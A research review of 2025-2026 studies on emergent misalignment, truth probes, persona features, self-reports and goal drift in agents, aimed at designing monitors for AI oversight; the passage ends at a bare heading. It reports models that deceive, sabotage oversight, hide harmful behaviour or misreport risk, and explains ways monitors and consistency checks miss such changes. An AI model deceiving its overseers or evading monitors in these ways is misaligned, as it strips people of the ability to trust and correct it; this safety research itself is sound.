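Stronger models still have trouble acting on what they know during long tasks. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, put four models in charge of ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. The model has to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly figures. It must write down its reasons for each order, which creates a weekly record of its stated beliefs.

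Each model's score compares its costs with those of two programs. The first, which scores 0, orders by a fixed rule and ignores every sign of trouble. The second, which scores 1, receives the same figures as the model, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses accordingly. In one simulation the first program spent $9,101, the second $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's score was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) ≈ 0.26.

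| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models were about equally good at detecting disruptions, usually in the week they began, but two of the models would have done better on average by ignoring them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, then counted 104 units held up by the congestion as stock it could rely on. It ordered nothing, although it had been out of stock for two weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by buying so much protection that the costs continued after the canal reopened.

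These results don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's. Deciding whether to screen a patient takes one step, from a probability to a choice. Knowing that a port is congested doesn't determine how much to order, by which route or when, so a model can state the right belief and still plan badly. Most of these bad orders aren't inconsistencies, because no simple rule connects the belief about the port to one correct order. Counting units held up at the port as available is closer to a real contradiction, but a monitor would have to understand the business to notice it.

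When the right action is obvious, reasoning can close most of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models recognise that a task needs an outside tool with whether they use one. In a version of Qwen3 that answers without extended reasoning, recognising the need but not using a tool was 42.6 percentage points more common than using a tool without recognising the need. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

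### What the link leaves open about harm

A capable model's stated probability is therefore a good guide to its simple decisions, provided the model reasons first. This supports tests such as MASK, which assume that a model has beliefs steady enough to lie about. It also means that when such a model acts against its stated belief, the conflict is unusual enough to deserve attention.

An agent's beliefs about the facts don't alone determine whether it acts harmfully. Suppose two agents each believe there is a 10% chance that a command will erase a customer's records. One refuses to run anything with a risk above 1%, and the other accepts any risk below 50%. Their beliefs are equally consistent, but only the second agent runs the command. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the agents would differ in the threshold t, not the belief z. A developer could estimate an agent's thresholds from its decisions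 in safe tests and watch for changes, but none of these experiments tested whether a shift in thresholds comes before harmful behaviour.

A dishonest model could also pass the tests. Yamin and colleagues warn that theirs cannot rule out deliberate misreporting. A model that halved every risk it reported would satisfy both conditions, because the halved numbers contain the same information as the real ones and rise in the same order. Its reports would predict its decisions very well but would still mislead anyone who believed them.

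*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gives direct evidence that what a model says about a harmful request can poorly predict what it does. It compares models' replies in chat with their behaviour when they have the same request and tools to carry it out. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 9.8% (Command-R) and 51.9% (a Qwen model) led to an unsafe tool call. Changing the general instructions affected these figures but didn't eliminate the mismatch. A refusal expresses a policy more than a belief, so this is not quite a conflict between belief and action. As in the refund case, the contradiction also comes too late to be a warning, and a developer who ran the test with tools would have seen the unsafe call without comparing it with the chat reply.

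Asking a model what it would do if it had the tools doesn't avoid this difficulty. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the answer is useful only if the model can predict its own behaviour. To check that, a tester has to compare the model's predictions with its behaviour as an agent, which the questionnaire was supposed to reveal.

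## How beliefs shift when fine-tuning makes a model misaligned

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Researchers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and test whether its beliefs change or start to conflict before its answers become harmful. If they do, a developer could stop the training in time. Most of the relevant experiments compare finished models, though, and only a few follow a model through training.

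### How deeply a model holds a belief

A model that states a falsehood after fine-tuning may have come to believe it or may only be repeating it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues designed tests to distinguish the two (*Believe It or Not*, 2025). They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured what they call belief depth.

A deeply held belief should affect tasks that never mention it. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The belief should also survive a challenge, so they told the model that it had learned something false, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, the model's activations for the false claim should resemble those for true claims.

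The results depended on how the researchers introduced the fact. When they put it in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in its work but often gave it up in an argument. When they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, the model usually defended it, even after long reasoning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods. This produced stronger beliefs than a prompt alone, but the model still gave them up in long conversations.

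Blatant falsehoods were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet it spotted the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model contradicted itself even though it was not concealing anything. Truth probes could also overstate how deeply a model held a belief. They classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true, although the model abandoned many of them under pressure.

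### Role-play and emergent misalignment

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, adapted these tests to compare models that play a part with models that have become misaligned. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They trained another copy on harmful medical advice, and 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned.

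The researchers tested whether a model would defend a false claim by writing the claim into its side of the conversation and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They tested whether it would reason from the claim by asking a question whose answer depended on it. They also applied truth probes and rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. The table shows how much higher the false claims scored than in the original model.

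| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The role-playing models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, but when challenged they often withdrew their false claims while staying in character. The misaligned model was much more committed to its false claims, and its activations had changed more.

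Fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifted beliefs most on subjects far from medicine. Probe scores rose by 0.29 for claims that deny historical atrocities and by 0.27 for claims that praise the people responsible. Scores for claims that AI should dominate humans rose by only 0.12, and on the smaller Qwen 3 8B they fell by 0.10. A developer who probed only for beliefs about AI taking control could therefore miss the change.

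The two rows of the table cover different claims. The role-play figures are for outdated beliefs, while the misaligned model's 0.28 is for claims about atrocities and its other figures cover 13 subjects. The misaligned model also defended false claims at high rates in general, even about simple facts. This general tendency can't fully explain why it defended misaligned falsehoods, because it defended them more often (56%) than truths it had stated (35%).

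The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace and another on harmful medical advice, with 7,049 examples each. Probe scores rose by 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the medical model. The medical model defended its false claims 46% of the time, compared with 3% for the Lovelace model. In the main experiment, the same number of medical examples raised probe scores by only 0.28, so the exact size of the shift isn't very stable.

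Character training, a more intensive method, trains a model towards a written description of a character's outlook. It produced deep beliefs without harmful data. Models trained this way defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, close to the misaligned model's rates. Their probe scores also changed, though less. A large change in belief therefore doesn't prove that a model has become dangerous.

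### When the gap between speech and belief shrinks

These results create a problem for any monitor that looks for a gap between what a model says and what its activations encode, because the gap shrinks if fine-tuning shifts both in the same direction. Suppose the original model denies a false claim and its probe score for the claim is 0. After fine-tuning, the model asserts the claim, which counts as 1. If role-play training raises the probe score to 0.05, the gap is 0.95, but if training on harmful medical advice raises it to 0.28, the gap is 0.72. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama on three harmful datasets at once, which made 38% of its answers misaligned and raised the probe score by 0.51, so the gap in that model would be only 0.49.

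The monitor would rank the role-player as the most worrying of the three models and the most misaligned model as the least. The numbers are only illustrative, since a probe score is not a probability, but the ranking would be wrong whenever a model's beliefs shift along with what it says. Measuring each model's change from the original gives 0.05, 0.28 and 0.51, which is the right order. A developer should therefore save the original model and ask it and every later version the same questions.

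That comparison also depends on whether the probe is frozen or refitted. Emergent misalignment changed the direction in Llama's activations that best separates true from false, while role-play hardly changed it. For atrocity denial, the rise was 0.29 with probes refitted to the misaligned model and 0.48 with a frozen probe. The claims moved towards true with both methods, which is more convincing than either result alone.

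Limited evidence suggests that beliefs may shift while harmful answers are still rare. A Qwen 2.5 14B model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.3% of the time, but its probe score for atrocity denial rose by 0.23. In a version trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 12.6% of the time, the score rose by 0.41. The first model therefore had more than half the shift in belief with about a tenth of the misaligned answers. However, these are two finished models trained on different data, and nobody checked whether the belief changed before the answers did in either one.

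### Asking models about themselves

An easier approach is to ask a model whether it is harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on 15 variants of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned the full, mini and nano sizes on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, then tried to realign the models with correct answers or secure code.

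To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each, and kept the most harmful one. They also asked each model how it would prefer to act in various situations and whether it was, for example, good or evil, or honest or dishonest. In one version of this self-rating, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The scores in the table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and are averages over the three model sizes.

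| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, realigned | Code, misaligned | Code, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 variants, measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with self-ratings and 0.90 with stated intentions. A misaligned model will often describe itself as harmful, at least if nobody has trained it to deny this.

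The ratings were least reliable after realignment. The full-size trivia model's harmfulness fell to 0.18, so the average of 0.43 across the three sizes implies that the mini and nano models still averaged about 0.56. Yet the average self-rating across all three was only 0.14. A developer who relied on self-ratings to check the realignment would have accepted two models that were still harmful. Intentions were even more misleading, falling from 0.92 to 0.09.

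The researchers measured both self-ratings and harmfulness after each variant's training had ended. A self-rating that rises along with harmfulness can make a longer test unnecessary, but it doesn't reveal the harm in advance.

Misaligned models also become inconsistent about who they are. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked models "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped similar answers. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer. After harmful fine-tuning, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. However, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave mostly accurate and consistent answers until the researchers told it to respond in the form of Python code.

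This instability may contribute to misalignment as well as accompany it. Tagade and colleagues trained two other models on randomly assigned author labels, so that they confused their own writing with another model's. When this training was combined with harmful fine-tuning, in either order, the models became more misaligned than after harmful fine-tuning alone. They conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises a model's normal character rather than giving it a coherent evil one. If so, consistency checks should detect some sign of it, but the GPT-4.1 exception shows that a model can be misaligned and still describe itself consistently.

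A participant in an AI safety course tested the early-warning claim by asking whether a model's description of itself changes before its behaviour does. The participant trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B on data containing up to 50% insecure code. Each copy answered questions about its identity, then six more that pressed it to justify and examine its answers. The self-descriptions sounded more certain as the share of insecure code grew. On an index based on word counts, certainty rose from 0 to 0.54 at 50% insecure code, compared with 0.19 for a copy trained only on secure code.

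The harm scores can't be used to measure how long before harm a warning came, because the original model already wrote insecure code and there was no clear point at which harm began. On a scale of 0 to 100, the copy trained on secure code scored 72.8, while the copies trained with 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% insecure code scored 78.4, 74.4, 65.4 and 84.5. These copies were also trained separately, so they don't represent successive stages of the same training. The project tested a single small model, used only four questions to measure the changes, and counted confident words, which may change without any change in belief.

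The follow-up questions did draw more evasive answers from a copy that had learned to hide its harmful behaviour. GPT-4o gave this copy's opening answers an evasiveness score of 17.5, slightly below the 20.1 it gave the copy trained on secure code. By the fifth question, the hiding copy's score had risen to 38.1. This suggests monitors should press a model on its answers, though the result needs testing on more than one model.

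### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of the effect inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with at most 64 active on each token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as sarcasm.

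The researchers compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from misaligned models to see whether it suppressed them. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

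*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features also returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The features therefore influence behaviour, which has not been shown for most truth probes.

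The evidence for an early warning comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones. With health advice, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad, and with code, at 75%. The toxic persona feature had already increased substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

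The warning appears at a lower share of bad data than misaligned answers do, not at an earlier point in training. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the one trained on 5% bad data had finished training without giving any measured misaligned answers. Whether the warning about that model was early or false depends on what the developer does next. It would be useful if the developer was about to add more of the same data. If training was over, the warning would be about a model that had passed its test and might never do harm. The feature is most clearly useful for checking training data.

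In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature therefore revealed a problem that the main test had missed, but not before the harmful behaviour had appeared.

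Monitoring the toxic persona feature can also miss misaligned answers. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human writing gave misaligned, slightly garbled answers while the feature was barely active. Wang and colleagues think these models had a different problem. They also point out that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and that it was easy to produce. A developer searching for an unknown problem would have neither advantage.

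### Following a model through training

Persona vectors, developed by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, are a simpler way to track a change of character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how the researchers compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with those when it was prompted to suppress it, and used the difference as a direction for that trait. They made directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and found that they could use these to predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

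In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) directly tested how early a personality change can be detected, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. For example, a model that scores 4.0 for harmlessness before training and 3.1 at step 30 has moved by −0.9.

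The researchers then built a monitor, a statistical model that uses the seven changes to estimate what percentage of a language model's answers will be misaligned. They fitted it on runs with known results and tested it on three new datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, and its AUROC was 0.989. A monitor based on a single "evil" vector, following Chen and colleagues, missed 8 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones.

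Despite this accuracy, the monitor gave little advance warning, with a median lead of zero. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, 4 triggered the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and 4 afterwards. The lead was longer, averaging ten steps, when Llama was trained on risky financial advice. All five false alarms also came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early warnings in a sense. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the experiment couldn't detect a lead shorter than that.

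The monitor can distinguish dangerous training from ordinary training. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about extreme sports, with reckless answers in one version and sensible answers in the other. The sensible answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. The pattern of change across the seven traits was more informative than the total amount.

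The method failed, however, when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration didn't solve the problem. Comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal only what has changed, so the developer needs independent evidence that the earlier version was safe. The seven traits also aren't beliefs about particular facts, and the method doesn't look for contradictions. Among these studies, this one most directly tests how early a warning can come during fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether inconsistent beliefs would give an earlier one.

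Some runs do seem to leave time for a warning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code over 40 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any broader misalignment appeared, so a developer who stopped at the last safe checkpoint would have kept most of the intended skill. Ordinary tests can already detect this gap between narrow and broad misbehaviour, so a method based on beliefs would have to give a warning earlier or with fewer resources.

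### Doubts about the warning signs

Earlier researchers reported that a model's weights changed direction sharply around the time it became misaligned, but this sign did not hold up in a later study. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B while fine-tuning the model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the change in the model's answers. In later phases, the weights swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

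Their results also show that a flaw in the data can be mistaken for a finding. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer misaligned it. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues conclude that evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment is limited. They measured changes in the weights and the size of the training updates in one model. They didn't test persona features, trait directions or truth probes, so their results don't refute the findings of Wang, Nghiem or Sturgeon and their colleagues. But the results are a reason to check that any internal signal still appears when the dataset changes, even in something as trivial as the length of the answers.

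Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model less capable overall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found that answers became less coherent in every model. Deception usually increased as well. A rise in contradictions during such training could therefore come from damage to the model's abilities. To check this, a developer would need to compare the model with one that had lost similar abilities through harmless training.

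The same work found that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. These choices also affect lead time, the gap between a warning signal and the start of harm. Suppose a signal rises at step 30, when 2% of a model's answers are misaligned, and the share reaches 7% at step 40. The signal came up to ten steps early if harm begins at 6%, but it may have come too late if harm begins at 1%. Researchers who report a lead time should define harm before they look at the signal, and show whether the signal still comes first under a stricter definition.

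## Beliefs and goals over long tasks

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but an agent can also change during a single task while its weights stay fixed. Its context, the text it uses to choose its next step, grows to include everything it reads and writes. After a hundred steps, the original instructions may be a small part of that text. If the agent's goal drifts, using a monitor to question the agent about its goal, situation and plans might reveal conflicts among its answers before it does any damage.

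### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far an agent drifted from its assigned goal in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the agent to pursue a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of its portfolio. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards profit instead, though none directly ordered it to change its goal. The two goals required buying different stocks, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's purchases without relying on its statements.

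The main score compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Without the baseline, an agent that was merely bad at choosing stocks would seem to have drifted.

In some runs the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal, then recognise when to switch back. For these runs the researchers added an inaction score, which measures how much more of the final portfolio remained in the old, profitable stocks than in the baseline.

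All four models tested in 2025 drifted to some extent. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for an emissions goal. Telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal greatly reduced the drift. In the runs with a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

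Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, so a long context alone was not enough to cause it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

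### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models and a score that describes the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that suit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

If $70 million of a $100 million budget is in suitable stocks and $30 million is in unsuitable ones, the drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent can bring its drift back to zero by correcting its portfolio.

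The researchers tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Each had a profit goal and faced pressure to reduce emissions. None drifted from the profit goal in 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, although the older GPT-4o mini did.

The newer models did much worse when they continued a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Each model received the record of one such run in its context and continued for ten steps. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini also drifted, generally further than GPT-4o mini had. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

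In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record covered 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal and ten more after it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept their existing low-emission stocks.

A model's record of its own actions can have the same effect. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude was much better at noticing the change, and in one run wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

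A consistency check would catch an agent that says its goal is profit while holding on to poorly performing green stocks, but it would miss some other failures. In one run where Qwen3 adopted GPT-4o mini's drift, it also wrote about the fund's commitment to sustainability, so its words matched its actions even though both conflicted with the system prompt. Arike and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked agents to state their goals. GPT-4o mini named a goal that conflicted with its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A monitor should therefore compare an agent's stated goal with its original instructions as well as with its actions. This evidence is only concurrent, however, because the agents stated their goals at the end of each run, after any drift had happened.

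Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did poorly after the takeover until Menon and colleagues added a sentence to clarify that the budget included money already invested. A short test of instruction-following is also a poor substitute for a long run. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than Gemini or Claude, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift.

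The results also depend on the task. In a second simulation, the agent managed the queue in a hospital emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Only Qwen3 still drifted notably after taking over a record made under pressure. In this test, drifting meant treating the sickest patients first, so the score measures departure from instructions, which is not always harmful.

More recent agents have kept to their goals through much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games over roughly a thousand model calls and kept to the requested game 96% to 100% of the time. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal. A monitor that treated every departure from the initial plan as drift would have raised mostly false alarms.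 But the benchmark tests ordinary building work, so these figures don't measure how the agents would respond to a misleading record.

### Choices that a model never states

The trading agents always had their goal in the system prompt. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can keep to a choice that appears nowhere in the text. The model secretly picked one of ten numbers or things, and another model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had picked, so the question couldn't affect later answers in the main game.

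A model can change its choice without contradicting itself. If it switches from a polar bear to a panda, its earlier answers may all be true of both animals. The table shows how often the choice changed in the number game and how many dialogues contained a visible contradiction. The last two rows show versions of Qwen2.5-14B that the researchers fine-tuned.

| Model | Turns on which the choice changed | Dialogues with a contradiction |
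|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 100% |
| Trained to keep its probabilities close to its first choice | 14% | 100% |
| Trained on answers about its choice | 32% | 14% |

GPT-4o changed its number in every dialogue but never visibly contradicted itself. One of the two kinds of training made the hidden choice steadier but left the contradictions, while the other removed most of the contradictions but hardly steadied the choice. Checking the visible answers for consistency would therefore have been a poor way to tell whether the choice had changed.

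Luo and colleagues call these changes goal drift, but the models may never have chosen a number. The game doesn't require a model to choose one until someone asks for it, and the model could then produce a number that fits its earlier answers. The models kept to their choice when the researchers wrote it into the context, which is consistent with this explanation. The game therefore provides little evidence about goals that an agent can reread. It does suggest that these models would have trouble keeping to a secret plan through a long task without writing it down, though an aim learned in training would be stored in the weights and wouldn't have to be remembered.

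*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a line of reasoning gets longer. It compared models' choices before and after extending the context, using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, to separate consistency from the ability to find the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures, so, as in the number game, more consistent beliefs did not guarantee fewer visible errors.

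### When the truth direction reverses

A monitor could read an agent's activations throughout the task instead of relying on its answers, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a serious obstacle in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations for correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. Some training prompts announced "opposite day", when the model should give wrong answers, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the prompt called for.

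The researchers then replayed conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model claims to be conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At each stage they measured the margin by which the probe scored correct answers above incorrect ones. If a correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the margin is 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3 and the probe classifies the two answers backwards.

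For general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. Gemma's answers changed too:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The model's answers and the probe's readings reversed together, so a monitor that checks for disagreement between them could miss the change. The same could happen after harmful fine-tuning. Testing the model on general facts wouldn't reveal the change either, so a monitor would have to test it on the subject of the task.

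Lampinen and colleagues think the reversal reflects a role the model is playing, not a lasting change in what it believes. When they replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with each speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be harder to monitor this way. Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, usually did worse than chance on the topic of a long conversation and was sometimes unreliable even on general facts.

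The experiments covered only a few conversations, none of which involved an agent working towards a goal. The results show that a probe's readings can reverse during a conversation, but not that a reversal leads to harmful action.

### Whether beliefs change before actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, came closer to measuring lead time. Before and after ten rounds of debate with another model, they recorded models' views on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and which tools the models chose in related tasks. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its tool choices. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated views and 40.0% of its tool choices, so anyone tracking only its stated views would have underestimated the change in its behaviour.

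In a separate test, one model tried to persuade another for between two and ten rounds. Stated views changed early, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. Changes in stated views would have to come first to serve as an early warning, but these figures are averages over many conversations, so they don't show that the conversations in which views changed early were the ones in which behaviour changed later. The models also had no assigned goal to drift from, and some may have changed their views for good reasons.

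*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) examined whether GPT-4o mini's beliefs or its actions went wrong first in each run. The model worked in simulated worlds where objects moved, routes closed and tools became unavailable, and the researchers checked its recorded beliefs against the truth.

| Type of task | Runs | Beliefs failed first | Actions failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations and routes | 2,210 | 49.0% | 1.3% |
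| Tools that depend on one another | 603 | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| All | 2,813 | 49.2% | 11.8% |

In the location and route worlds, the agent's beliefs were often near or below the failure threshold of 60% accuracy from the start, which weakens the seemingly promising results there. In the tool tasks, beliefs and behaviour were about equally likely to fail first. Across all the runs, the median gap between the two failures was zero steps. The experiment also measured false beliefs rather than contradictory ones, and the agent's goal never changed.

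Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tried to detect goal drift with monitors that didn't ask about beliefs. The monitors learned what each step of a healthy run looks like from its text, its tool calls and the model's confidence in its words. They caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five datasets. Every monitor that judged steps by how surprising they were missed slow drift. Only a measure of the run's self-consistency detected it, and only weakly. A language model that read the steps caught all 21 cases of goal drift in its test, so a method based on contradictions would have to warn earlier or use less compute.

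None of these studies measured both contradictory beliefs and goal drift in the same run and showed that one came before the other. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues measured beliefs at every step, but the agent's goal was fixed.

### The missing measurement

The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Every five steps, say, researchers would copy the agent's entire context, including its reasoning, ask the copy about its goal, its situation and its plan, and discard the copy, as in the number game. A trading agent might say that its goal is profit, that a solar company has the lowest expected growth of its options, and that it plans to invest all its new money in that company. These answers would conflict even before the agent bought anything. The questions would have to concern the task itself, and the scoring would have to allow for answers that change because of new information.

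As with harm in the fine-tuning experiments, researchers would have to define a departure in advance. No accepted definition exists, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which describes the proposed measures as early and non-standardised. The definition should not count a change of plan as a departure if the new plan serves the same goal.

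A statistical model could then estimate the chance of a departure in the next five steps:

log odds of departure = a + b × contradictions now + c × context length + d × departures so far.

Contradictions give some advance warning if b is clearly above zero and including them improves forecasts on new runs. The formula should include context length because both contradictions and departures may become more common as the text grows.

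Earlier departures from the expected path matter even more. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that each tool call off that path makes another more likely. Suppose agents that have already departed have a 50% chance of departing again, and the rest have a 10% chance of departing, whether or not they contradict themselves. If 80 of 100 agents with contradictions have already departed, 42 of the 100 will make a new departure. If only 20 of 100 agents without contradictions have already departed, 18 will. Contradictions would seem to more than double the risk, even though they would only be a sign of earlier departures.

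The experiment also needs runs in which some agents drift and others don't. Direct pressure no longer produces enough drift in recent models, and an inherited record may produce it on the first step, leaving no time for a warning. Tasks with a temporary goal are more suitable, because researchers can question the agent throughout the temporary phase and then see whether it switches goals. Menon and colleagues found that the same model often did well in one run and badly in another, so researchers could compare runs of one model instead of comparing different models.

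## False alarms, missed harm and what an alarm is worth

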